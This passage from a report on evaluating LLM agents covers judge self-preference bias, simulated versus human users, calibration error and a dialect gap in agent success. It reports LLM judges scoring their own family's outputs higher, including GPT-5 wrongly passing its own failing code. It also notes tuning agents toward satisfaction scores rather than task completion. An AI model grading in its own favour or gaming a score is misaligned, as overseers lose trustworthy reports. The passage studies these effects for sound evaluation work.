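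Measuring the bias is difficult because a judge's own family may really have written the better answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open-weight families compare pairs of answers, making 9,312 judgments. No judge saw answers that it had written itself. If $P(j, c)$ is the average support that judge family $j$ gives to answers from family $c$, the bias of family $f$ is

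$$P(f, f) - \frac{1}{3} \sum_{j \neq f} P(j, f)$$

This comparison keeps the answers the same and changes only the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 on average and the other three judges gave them 0.544, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. All four judges scored their own family's answers higher than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing each judge's scores for its own family with its scores for the other families would have been misleading. It would have put Qwen's bias at 16 points and the Yi family's at about zero, largely because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

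Judges may favor text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. Such text was more predictable to them, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated bias by 61%, although this adjustment can't prove the cause. If familiarity contributes to the bias, hiding which model wrote each answer should do little to reduce it. In tests on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding authorship removed only about 8% of the bias.

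Judges can still favor their own outputs when asked factual questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether pieces of code would pass particular tests and compared the verdicts with the real results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. On medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Two Llama judges, however, were less likely to overrate their own medical answers than other models'. In a separate test of instruction-following, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

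GAUGE provides some evidence that judges favour their own model family when scoring whole conversations with agents. Opus 4.8 gave higher scores than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points larger on the 7-point scale for Claude agents than for the rest. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to Opus 4.8 favouring its own family, but GPT-5.5 being too hard on Claude agents could produce the same result. Both judges put the same three OpenAI configurations at the top, while ranking by reward put those third, seventh and ninth and an Anthropic model first. The two judges' rankings still had a correlation of 0.92, so the bias is more likely to push an agent over a fixed pass mark than to rearrange a whole ranking, though it could easily change the order of two agents with close scores.

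### When to trust the cheap test

Bodhwani and colleagues recommend that a team first compare the judge with a verifiable reward on a representative benchmark, to learn which differences between agents the judge can detect, and then use the judge alone for comparisons of that kind. The team should repeat the check when it changes the judge or the simulated user, when the agents under comparison change, or when the candidates are close. If the judge and an agent come from the same provider, the team should also use a judge from another provider to help set any pass mark. Bodhwani and colleagues advise against ever choosing a version on its satisfaction score alone, especially when a team repeatedly adjusts an agent to raise that score. The agent could easily end up sounding better without completing more tasks.

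Checking whether each conversation reached a normal end is easy and catches agents that stop halfway. In the experiment with crippled agents, this check tracked the reward slightly better than the judge did. But 96.5% of the 1,485 failures among the 25 ordinary agents ended normally, so the check would have missed them. Guy also found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes to the data.

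Averaging all four judges didn't help with near-equal pairs. The average chose the worse agent in 27 of the 87 pairs, as many as the best judge alone, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Declining to choose when the gap between two agents' judge scores could be sampling noise reduced the error rate from 31% to about 15%, but it left more than half of the near-equal pairs undecided. For those, a team needs the verifiable reward and enough tasks to separate agents that are only a few points apart.

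## Comparing rankings of LLM assistants from simulated and human users

Both of GAUGE's rankings came from conversations with a simulated customer. People might have ranked the agents differently, as in the eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge, where the human and simulated evaluations had different winners. For LLM assistants, the most detailed evidence comes from SimulatorArena, in which people and simulated users worked on the same tasks with the same nine models.

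### The human conversations

Dou and colleagues recruited 107 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers had 450 conversations with a maths tutor and 459 with a writing assistant, about 50 per model for each task. The nine models ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to two small Phi-3 models from Microsoft, and all are now more than two years old.

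The workers chose their own problem or topic, because people who get a random one tend to have shallow, generic conversations. Students picked from 1,000 maths problems that were hard enough for adults. Writers chose to write an email or letter, a blog post, or a piece of creative writing. Before using the assistant, they answered at least six questions about what they wanted to say. Afterwards, everyone rated the assistant from 1 to 10. Students also submitted an answer, and writers rated the finished document.

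Such ratings vary a lot between people. Among 186 pairs of workers who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, 42% gave ratings more than a point apart. In tutoring, 56% did, though there were only 34 such pairs, and in about a third of them one student solved the problem and the other didn't. A simulated user that knows nothing about the individual therefore has little chance of predicting one person's rating.

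### Building a profile from a conversation

Dou and colleagues first tried a simulated user without a profile. They gave GPT-4o the maths problem or the basic facts about the document, and had it reason about the conversation before writing each message. Its messages were polite and far too long, averaging 90 words in tutoring compared with 16 for people.

The remedy was a profile of each worker, which GPT-4o extracted from their conversation. One part covered what the person knew or wanted. For a student, GPT-4o listed the concepts in the problem's solution and rated the student's grasp of each on four levels, from "knows well" to "not introduced". For a writer, it recorded preferences such as how formal the document should be or how to sign off an email.

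The other part covers style. Dou and colleagues started with 21 traits of their own, such as spelling and message length, then showed GPT-4o ten real conversations alongside simulated versions and asked which traits distinguished the two. After ten rounds they had more than 60 traits, which they reduced to 29 for tutoring and 28 for writing. These cover both writing style, such as grammar mistakes or mathematical notation, and interaction style, such as how often the person asks for clarification or how they respond to a correction. Dou and colleagues could also give the simulated user a message-length range based on the person's shortest and longest messages.

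The simulated user then worked with the same assistant on the same problem or topic as the person. With the profile that worked best in tutoring, the simulated user's messages averaged 24 words.

### Rating the conversations and counting the cost

GPT-4o also rated each simulated conversation from 1 to 10, using the criteria given to people. Dou and colleagues chose GPT-4o after testing five models as raters of the real conversations. They adjusted people's ratings for how harsh or generous each person was, then averaged both sets of ratings within groups. Each group combined one of nine models with one of three difficulty levels in tutoring or one of three document types in writing, which made 27 groups for each task.

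Across these groups, profiles raised Spearman's rho between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, rho was 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing. Some of the remaining disagreement therefore comes from the rater and would persist even if the simulated user behaved exactly like a person.

A tutoring conversation cost 9 cents with a simulated user given a profile and $5.33 with a human. For writing, the costs were 10 cents and $6.50. Dou and colleagues spent about $50,000 on model calls across all their experiments and about $10,000 on the human study, so the savings look smaller once the research is included. A team that reused their design could avoid most of this expense but would still need some real conversations to extract profiles from.

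### Ranking 27 groups or nine assistants

A developer choosing an assistant needs a ranking of nine systems, but the 27 groups count each system three times, once per difficulty level. A weak tutor is likely to be weak at every level, so its three groups largely repeat the same information. Some groups are also small, with only eight tutoring conversations per model at the easiest level.

The appendix to SimulatorArena also gives correlations for single conversations and for whole assistants. The table shows rho for the simulated user without a profile and for the one with the best profile.

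| Unit of comparison | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, best profile | Writing, no profile | Writing, best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations (427 and 459) | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Groups (27) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Assistants (9) | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

In tutoring, simulation ranked the assistants well with or without a profile. Judging by Kendall's tau, the simulated user without a profile put 34 of the 36 pairs of tutors in the same order as human users did, and the one with a profile put 31. A difference of three pairs is too small to show that profiles made the ranking worse, but there is no sign that they improved it. By the Fisher formula, the 95% interval for the 0.88 correlation runs from 0.42 to 0.98. Good agreement was also easier in tutoring because people's average ratings ranged widely, from 5.6 for the smaller Phi-3 model to 8.4 for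 GPT-4o.

On writing tasks, people rated seven of the nine assistants almost equally, with averages between 8.45 and 8.82. The two Phi-3 models averaged 5.9 and 7.5. Even if ratings of the same assistant had a standard deviation of only one point, the difference between two averages of 51 ratings would have a standard error of 0.2. The seven averages span less than twice that, so the human study doesn't establish an order of these seven assistants for the simulation to match.

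The Phi-3 models, which make up six of the 27 writing groups, probably account for much of the correlation across those groups too. If people and a simulated user both ranked those six groups last, and the simulated user ordered the other 21 at random, rho would average 0.52, close to the 0.55 that Dou and colleagues found without a profile. With the best profile, the simulation ordered 23 of the 36 pairs of writing assistants correctly. Fourteen of the 36 pairs compare a Phi-3 model with one of the other seven assistants. If the simulation got all 14 right, it got only eight or nine of the 21 pairs among those seven right, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

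Across the nine writing assistants, the Pearson correlation between scores from simulated and human users was 0.93, but Spearman's rho was 0.37. Pearson correlation is calculated from the scores rather than the ranks, so one or two very poor systems can bring it close to 1 even when the two rankings of the other systems are unrelated.

The ratings of the finished documents give a more favourable result. Across the nine assistants, rho rose from 0.57 without a profile to 0.90 with the full profile. But it fell to 0.63 when the simulated user also received a range for message length, a large change for a small adjustment. Because there are only nine assistants and most are nearly tied, the rho of 0.90 may be partly due to luck.

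The gain from profiles also depends on which profile the evaluator picks. In tutoring, the best profile contained only the interaction style, and the full profile reached 0.65, barely more than no profile. In writing, the full profile was best, and interaction style alone reached 0.61. Dou and colleagues explain that a maths problem has a fixed goal, so how the student interacts shapes the conversation most, while a writer's preferences matter more in an open-ended task. This explanation is reasonable, but they compared eleven simulated users on each task and picked the best ones using the same human ratings they used to measure agreement. A test on new conversations would probably show smaller gains.

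Simpler changes had effects of a similar size. In writing, telling the simulated user only the length of that person's messages raised rho to 0.71, as much as the full profile did. Keeping the best profile but replacing GPT-4o with other models as the user gave a rho between 0.65 and 0.73 in tutoring and between 0.60 and 0.74 in writing. Sounding human didn't guarantee a high rho either, as the simulated student that a judge model found hardest to tell from a real one had a rho of 0.63 in tutoring.

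### Profiles that already reflect the assistant

Each profile comes from the same conversation whose rating the simulation is supposed to predict. Suppose a tutor explains things badly, and the student keeps asking for clarification, sounds frustrated and never grasps the key concept. GPT-4o then writes a profile that presents these reactions as traits of the student. When the simulated student talks to the same tutor, the conversation is likely to go badly again and get a low rating that matches the real student's. Some of the agreement between simulated and human ratings may therefore come from information about the tutor that leaked into the profile. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues treat a similar effect as a fault in itself, where annoyance with one agent becomes a lasting trait of the simulated user.

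A fairer test would give every assistant the same set of users. Dou and colleagues did this when they used their best simulated users to test 18 assistants on 50 maths problems and 51 writing topics, although they didn't use the results to check agreement with people. The profiles still came from real conversations, but a profile from a bad conversation now affects every assistant. GPT-4o played the students and Gemini 2.0 Flash played the writers. Several of these assistants had also taken part in the human study, so their scores can be compared directly. In tutoring, seven of the nine assistants from the human study kept the same order as in people's ratings:

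| Assistant | Tutoring rating, people | Tutoring rating, simulated | Correct answers, people (%) | Correct answers, simulated (%) | Writing rating, people | Writing rating, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.41 | 8.84 | 78 | 76 | 8.45 | 9.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 | 8.66 | 66 | 76 | 8.47 | 9.06 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 | 65 | 84 | 8.53 | 9.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.56 | 64 | 76 | 8.63 | 8.98 |
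| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 | 8.08 | 70 | 64 | 8.49 | 8.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 | 50 | 46 | 8.67 | 8.82 |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 | 6.35 | 79 | 51 | 5.92 | 5.57 |

The comparison is rough because people and simulated users worked on different selections of tasks and the simulation used a later version of GPT-4o. It is still good evidence that leaked information doesn't explain all the agreement in tutoring. A simulated student can distinguish a good tutor from a mediocre one without a profile that reflects that tutor's mistakes.

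In the writing ratings, by contrast, people rated Llama 3.1 8B highest of these seven assistants, while the simulation ranked it second to last. But apart from Phi-3 medium, the assistants' averages are within about a quarter of a point of each other in both columns, so neither ranking means much.

Ranking the tutors by how many students solved the problem gives yet another order. Only eight of the 18 untied pairs of tutors are in the same order in the two columns of correct answers. With about 50 students per tutor, most of the human differences are small enough to be chance, but Phi-3 medium stands out. People gave it the lowest tutoring rating of the seven, yet 79% of its human students got the right answer, compared with 51% of simulated ones. Against its instructions, the model often gave away the solution in its first reply. Dou and colleagues excluded those conversations, which left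 33, but it may have given away the solution later in some of the rest. A tutor that gives away answers can have a high success rate without teaching anything, so an evaluator has to decide whether the ranking should reflect correct answers or the quality of tutoring.

### Simulated users that favoured their own model

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison that tested 15 models on 213 scenarios involving emotional conversations. In one, the user has lost a job after eight years and can't face telling the family. In another, the user demands a refund after the deadline, and the assistant has to refuse without making matters worse. After every reply, the model that plays the user also updates two scores from 0 to 100, one for how upset the user is and one for how willing the user is to trust or engage with the assistant. Each scenario defines a good and a bad outcome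 in advance, and the assistant's result depends on how far the scores have moved towards either one by the end.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues ran the whole test twice, first with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user and then with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For the human ranking, 42 annotators made 4,416 comparisons between pairs of anonymous models. Each time, an annotator received the same profile as the simulated user, talked to both models side by side and chose the one that had handled the situation better. The researchers combined these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that estimates each player's strength from wins and losses.

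The table shows the six models whose places differed most notably:

| Model | Rank with Qwen3-Max as user | Rank with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Each simulated user favoured its own model. Qwen3-Max came third with itself as the user but 11th with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second with itself but 10th with Qwen3-Max. Since the same model writes the user's messages and gives the scores, it may score its own model generously, respond better to familiar replies, or both. Dou and colleagues tested their raters on real conversations and found no sign that any of them favoured its own assistant. Evaluators should therefore check for this bias rather than assume it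 is present or absent.

Excluding the simulated user's own model from the rankings, rho between the simulated and human rankings was 0.82 with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Including that model lowers rho to 0.77 and 0.61, which are the more relevant values for ranking all 15 models. Two much weaker models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, came 14th and 15th in all three rankings. Excluding them as well as the simulated user's own model gives a rho of 0.71 for Qwen3-Max and 0.52 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

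Both simulated users put Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, but people preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro by 68 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash's rise to second place is less likely to be noise than Kimi's fall to tenth, because only nine Elo points separate eighth place from tenth. Zhu, Huang and colleagues suggest, based on a sample of the conversations, that people care more about how a model positions itself relative to the user. Gemini often wrote as if it and the user were facing the problem together, Claude sounded more like an outside helper, and Kimi sometimes included its private reasoning in a reply.

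The two simulated users' rankings correlated more closely with each other (rho of 0.93) than either did with the human ranking, and both placed the Gemini models lower than people did. Comparing the two simulated rankings is enough to detect each simulated user's favouritism towards particular models, but finding an error they share requires comparing them with the human ranking.

The human ranking also has weaknesses. The annotators were acting, and someone who reads that they have just lost a job may want different things from someone who really has. Zhu, Huang and colleagues also kept only annotators who had agreed with experts on more than 70% of the expert-checked trial comparisons. This excludes careless annotators but may also exclude people with unusual tastes.

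### How few studies use people as the reference

Few published studies compare rankings of LLM assistants from simulated and human users. The table lists five from 2025 and 2026, and there may be others. It gives the correlation over whole systems. For SimulatorArena, it uses the best profile, and for EIBench, it leaves out each simulated user's own model. The 95% intervals are calculated with the Fisher formula and don't account for choosing the best simulated user after seeing the results.

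| Study | Systems | Task | Human reference | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | 9 | Maths tutoring | Ratings by paid workers | ρ = 0.88 | 0.42 to 0.98 |
| Dou and colleagues | 9 | Writing | Ratings by paid workers | ρ = 0.37 | −0.42 to 0.84 |
| Zhu, Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-Max as user | 14 | Emotional conversations | Choices by annotators playing a part | ρ = 0.82 | 0.44 to 0.95 |
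| Zhu, Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user | 14 | Emotional conversations | Choices by annotators playing a part | ρ = 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.91 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 | Open conversation | Rankings by 497 paid participants | r = 0.98 | 0.33 to 1.00 |
| Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, prompted users | 14 | Mental-health support | Problems found in real users' conversations | r = 0.48 to 0.63 | −0.06 to 0.81 for the lowest, 0.15 to 0.87 for the highest |
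| Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, best trained user | 14 | Mental-health support | Problems found in real users' conversations | r = 0.82 | 0.51 to 0.94 |
| Zhou, Hsu and colleagues | 9 | Building apps, games and other products | Real users' reactions, labelled by a judge model | τ = 0.67 | 0.22 to 0.88 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because tau is usually lower than rho for the same pair of rankings, and Pearson's r doesn't measure rank correlation. All the estimates are positive, but most of the intervals include both weak and very strong agreement.

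In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) compared 14 versions of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, by the share of its messages that contained a problem in real and simulated conversations. GPT-5 identified the problems in both sets, so any it consistently misses are absent from both, which may inflate the correlation between the real and simulated results. General-purpose models that were only given instructions to act as users were unusually compliant and exposed fewer problems than real users did.

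The 0.98 from Kirk and colleagues is for the overall ranking. In single trials, the tau between a participant's ranking and the simulated version averaged only 0.11, compared with 0.57 between a participant's ranking and the order implied by the same person's ratings. The simulated users were also strongly biased by position. They ranked the first model in their prompt best in 45% of trials and the last model best in 7%, while people ranked the model in each position best in 23% to 29% of trials. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the models in every trial, so the bias averaged out over nearly 2,000 trials. If the models had always been listed in the same order, the overall ranking would mostly have reflected that order.

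In another version of the experiment, the simulated users read the participants' real conversations before ranking the models. They predicted individual participants' rankings better, with a tau of 0.22, but swapped the top two models in the overall ranking. Since participants rated those two almost equally, ordering them correctly is weak evidence that one method is better than the other.

Only two of the five studies, DIAL and the one by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, draw on people who were using a system for their own purposes. Both use a language model to turn those people's conversations into scores. In the other three, participants gave their own verdicts, but they were paid to take part. None of the five compares a simulated ranking with ratings given directly by a product's ordinary users.

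Other recent studies are related but don't compare how simulated and human users rank several LLM assistants. *AutoSim* (2026) and Zerhoudi rank search systems against relevance judgements, without live users. *ChatBench* (2025) has real and simulated users work with the same assistants, but includes only two. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compare 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks, but all of them talk to the same agent. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reuses the human ratings from SimulatorArena to test predictions for individual conversations, but doesn't rank the assistants. *CUEing User Simulators* acknowledges that its closer match to human success rates may not carry over to rankings, and that testing this would take human studies with several agents.

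Cost is probably one reason for the shortage. Suppose two writing assistants differ by 0.1 points in average rating, and the ratings of each have a standard deviation of one point. To detect the difference 80% of the time, an evaluator would need about 1,570 human conversations with each assistant. At $6.50 a conversation, these would cost about $10,000 per assistant.

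## Comparing agents' success rates with simulated and human users

An evaluator who can't afford to have people compare several agents can still have them test one, then check whether it succeeds as often with them as with simulated users. Two large studies from 2026 did this with τ-bench, keeping the agent, tasks and reward the same but having people play the customer.

For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four of 18 shop tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. In the Sim2Real study, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States, who together covered all 165 shop and airline tasks with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered every task once, so the study could also measure how much people differ from each other.

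| | *Lost in Simulation* | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | 18, shop only | 165, shop and airline |
| Conversations with people | nearly 1,400 | 495 |
| Models playing the customer | GPT-4o | 31 models |
| Personality cues in the instructions | Removed | Kept |
| Success with people (%) | 45.2 (US participants) | 63.6 |
| Success with simulated users (%) | 50.0 | up to 77.8 |

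Zhou and colleagues' agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose models as simulated users than with people, by up to 14 percentage points. A 14-point gap is too large to be due to chance, since the human rate has a standard error of about 2 points. The agent succeeded less often with four models fine-tuned to imitate people than with actual people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, and don't take it as a sign of realism.

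The 50.0% success rate in *Lost in Simulation* reflects how Seshadri and colleagues chose their tasks. They ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks from each of six levels of success, from 0% to 100%. On all 115 shop tasks, with GPT-4o in both roles, the agent succeeded 67.8% of the time.

That figure also depends on the model playing the customer. The same GPT-4o agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs. The two Claude figures varied by more than 3 points between runs, so the 9-point gap between them is probably real but imprecise. Seshadri and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better at playing a customer or had seen the published tasks in training.

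### Calibration error

Overall success rates can agree even when a simulation is wrong about nearly every kind of task. Both studies therefore sort tasks by difficulty and compare the rates within each group. If $h_i$ is the success rate with people in group $i$, $s_i$ is the rate with simulated users and $w_i$ is the group's share of the total, then

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i \, |h_i - s_i|$$

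Seshadri and colleagues weight each group by its share of the conversations with people, while Zhou and colleagues use its share of the tasks. Suppose an evaluator tests a restaurant booking agent on three groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Weight | Success in simulation (%) | Success with people (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.3 | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Moderate | 0.4 | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Easy | 0.3 | 95 | 90 | 5 |

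The overall success rate is 59.5% in both columns. The calibration error is $0.3 \times 25 + 0.4 \times 15 + 0.3 \times 5 = 15$ points, because the understatement on hard tasks no longer cancels the overstatement on the others. A restaurant that used the simulation to decide which requests to pass to its staff would send them hard requests that the agent can often handle.

In *Lost in Simulation*, the agent's success rate was also almost the same with US speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) as with simulated users (50.0%), but the calibration error was 11.7 points for this group and 15.1 for all US participants. The largest gaps were on the hardest tasks, where the agent's success rate was 0% with simulated users and 30.8% with people, and on moderate tasks, where it was 60% with simulated users and 39.0% with people.

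The result for the hardest tasks is partly an artifact of the method, because Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and to measure the simulated success rates. An agent that would succeed on a task one time in five still fails all five runs about a third of the time, which puts the task in the hardest group with a simulated success rate of 0%. The success rate with human users can't be lower than that, just as it can't be higher than the simulated rate of 100% in the easiest group. Sorting the tasks with one set of runs and measuring success with another would remove this bias. The gap on moderate tasks is harder to dismiss, since the rate with human users could have been either higher or lower than the simulated rate.

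Five runs are also too few to assign a task to a difficulty level reliably. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, 11 moved to a different level. They take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt, but about seven tasks would be expected to move by chance even if the first runs had measured every task's success rate exactly.

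Small samples inflate calibration error too, because the formula counts every random gap as positive. A group of 40 participants doing four tasks each has about 27 conversations per difficulty level. With a perfect simulated user, sampling error alone would still give a calibration error of about 7 points. When Zhou and colleagues compared three human groups with one another, the groups differed by 8.1 points on this measure, so a simulated user with an error of 8 points is as close to people as another group of people would be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an error of 8.1 points, GPT-4o 9.6 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 33.9.

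Zhou and colleagues have published two sets of calibration errors for the same models, with the behavioural scores unchanged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error is 21.6 points in the older set and 8.1 in the newer one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is 25.5 and 8.6. The measure evidently depends a good deal on how the researchers compute it, so small differences in error between simulated users probably mean little.

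### Differences between dialect, age and country groups

The agent in *Lost in Simulation* completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a difference that a single simulated user's success rate can't show. The calibration error was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers.

| Participants | Age | Success (%) | Calibration error (points) |
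|---|---|---|---|
| US, SAE | 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| US, SAE | 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| US, SAE | 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| US, AAVE | 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| US, AAVE | 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The gap between the two dialect groups is too large to be due to chance. After Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for SAE speakers as for AAVE speakers. The gap widened with age, from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, although the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

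It is less clear why the agent did worse with AAVE speakers. Seshadri and colleagues recruited white participants who said they mostly used SAE and Black participants who said they mostly used AAVE, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the two groups. It also didn't group participants by what they typed. The clearest difference was in actions with the wrong details, such as an exchange for the wrong item, which occurred in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers and 25.2% with SAE speakers. The agent may have misread some messages, or the participants may have given it different details.

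The larger calibration error for AAVE speakers mostly follows from their lower success rate. Every group's success rate is compared with the same simulated rate, which averages 50%, so a group with a 39% success rate must have a calibration error of at least about 11 points. The finding is still important for a shop with varied customers, because an evaluation with one standard simulated customer can't reveal whether its agent serves some customers much worse than others.

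### How simulated customers behave

Both studies also compared what simulated and human customers wrote. The table uses GPT-4o as the simulated customer because both studies tested it.

| Share of the customer's messages | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 | Zhou and colleagues |
| With a polite expression such as "please" | 15.3 | 49.0 | Zhou and colleagues |
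| With a polite expression such as "please" | 19.9 | 39.2 | *Lost in Simulation* |
| With a question | 9.8 | 18.8 | *Lost in Simulation* |
| With an expression of uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Switching to another request or approach | 8.4 | 19.1 | Zhou and colleagues |

The studies found simulated customers two or three times as polite as people, but their findings on message length seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues call simulated users too wordy, while Seshadri and colleagues found that GPT-4o averaged 13.4 words per message, within the range of 11.2 to 14.8 for their human groups. These findings can both be right, because people mix very short messages with long ones and GPT-4o hardly ever writes a short one, a difference that averages alone don't show.

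Simulated customers also disclose information sooner than people do. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. UserLM-8B, a small model fine-tuned to imitate users, included 4.8 names, numbers or similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

In one task from Zhou and colleagues' study, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent failed to find the account and asked again, and later the person couldn't identify the order, so the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. The agent had an easier conversation with GPT-4o, but with only one example of each, it's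 hard to say how much the wording contributed.

The two kinds of customer also reacted differently when the agent made a mistake. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. The person replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. The simulated customer, GPT-4o, apologized, asked for help finding the right booking and told the agent to add three bags to a different booking in the meantime. Across the study, people used accusing language more often than any of the simulated users.

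The evidence on reactions to errors is weaker than the evidence on style. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they searched all the customer's messages for words such as "useless" or "instead" without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. Someone who writes "I'd like the blue one instead" may just be choosing a product. Simulated customers can also express too much frustration. In a luggage exchange, GPT-4o's message included the phrase "cursed with bad luck", while the person on the same task just asked whether the exchange was possible.

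Zhou and colleagues argue that these habits together explain the higher success rates. This is plausible, but neither study isolates the effect of any one habit. In *Lost in Simulation*, telling GPT-4o to be less polite lowered the agent's success rate from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of only three conversations in 90.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index, which is the plain average of six parts. Four of them cover behaviour:

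- communication style, including politeness and message length
- information pattern, or how much the customer reveals and how early
- clarification, including questions and expressions of doubt
- error reaction, including frustration and changes of approach

Each of these four scores is an average over several features of the messages. If a feature has the value $M$ for the simulated user and $H$ for people, its score is

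$$100 \times \frac{2 \min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. The remaining two parts are 100 minus the calibration error and 100 minus the average gap between the simulated user's survey ratings and people's, with the gap measured as a percentage of the scale.

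| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Calibration error (points) | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 8.1 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 11.9 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 9.6 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 33.9 | 73.9 | 62.1 |
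| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 8.1 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, but this was well below the 92.7 that people score when compared with other people. Style was the weakest area for most models, and none scored above 61 on it. More capable models didn't reliably score higher. Claude Opus 4, for instance, scored 59.2, below the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

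In its survey ratings, GPT-5.1 was more generous than people about everything except whether the agent had completed the task, on which it was slightly harsher. It rated the agent's likeness to a human 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-option question, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-option question.

The index is a reasonable summary of how closely a simulated user resembles people, but a poor guide to whether that user will predict an agent's success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's success rates as closely as a second group of people would, yet it has the fourth-lowest index. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores higher even though its calibration error is four times as large. Calibration makes up only a sixth of the index, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's 26 points of error lower its index by about 4 points. The calibration error itself is more useful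 for predicting success rates.

The behavioural scores also weight every feature in a group equally. Dashes count as much as politeness towards the style score, although a customer's use of dashes is unlikely to make an agent fail. Because the formula depends on ratios, a simulated user that does something in 2% of messages when people do it in 1% scores 67, the same as if the rates were 40% and 20%.

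### When people and the reward disagree

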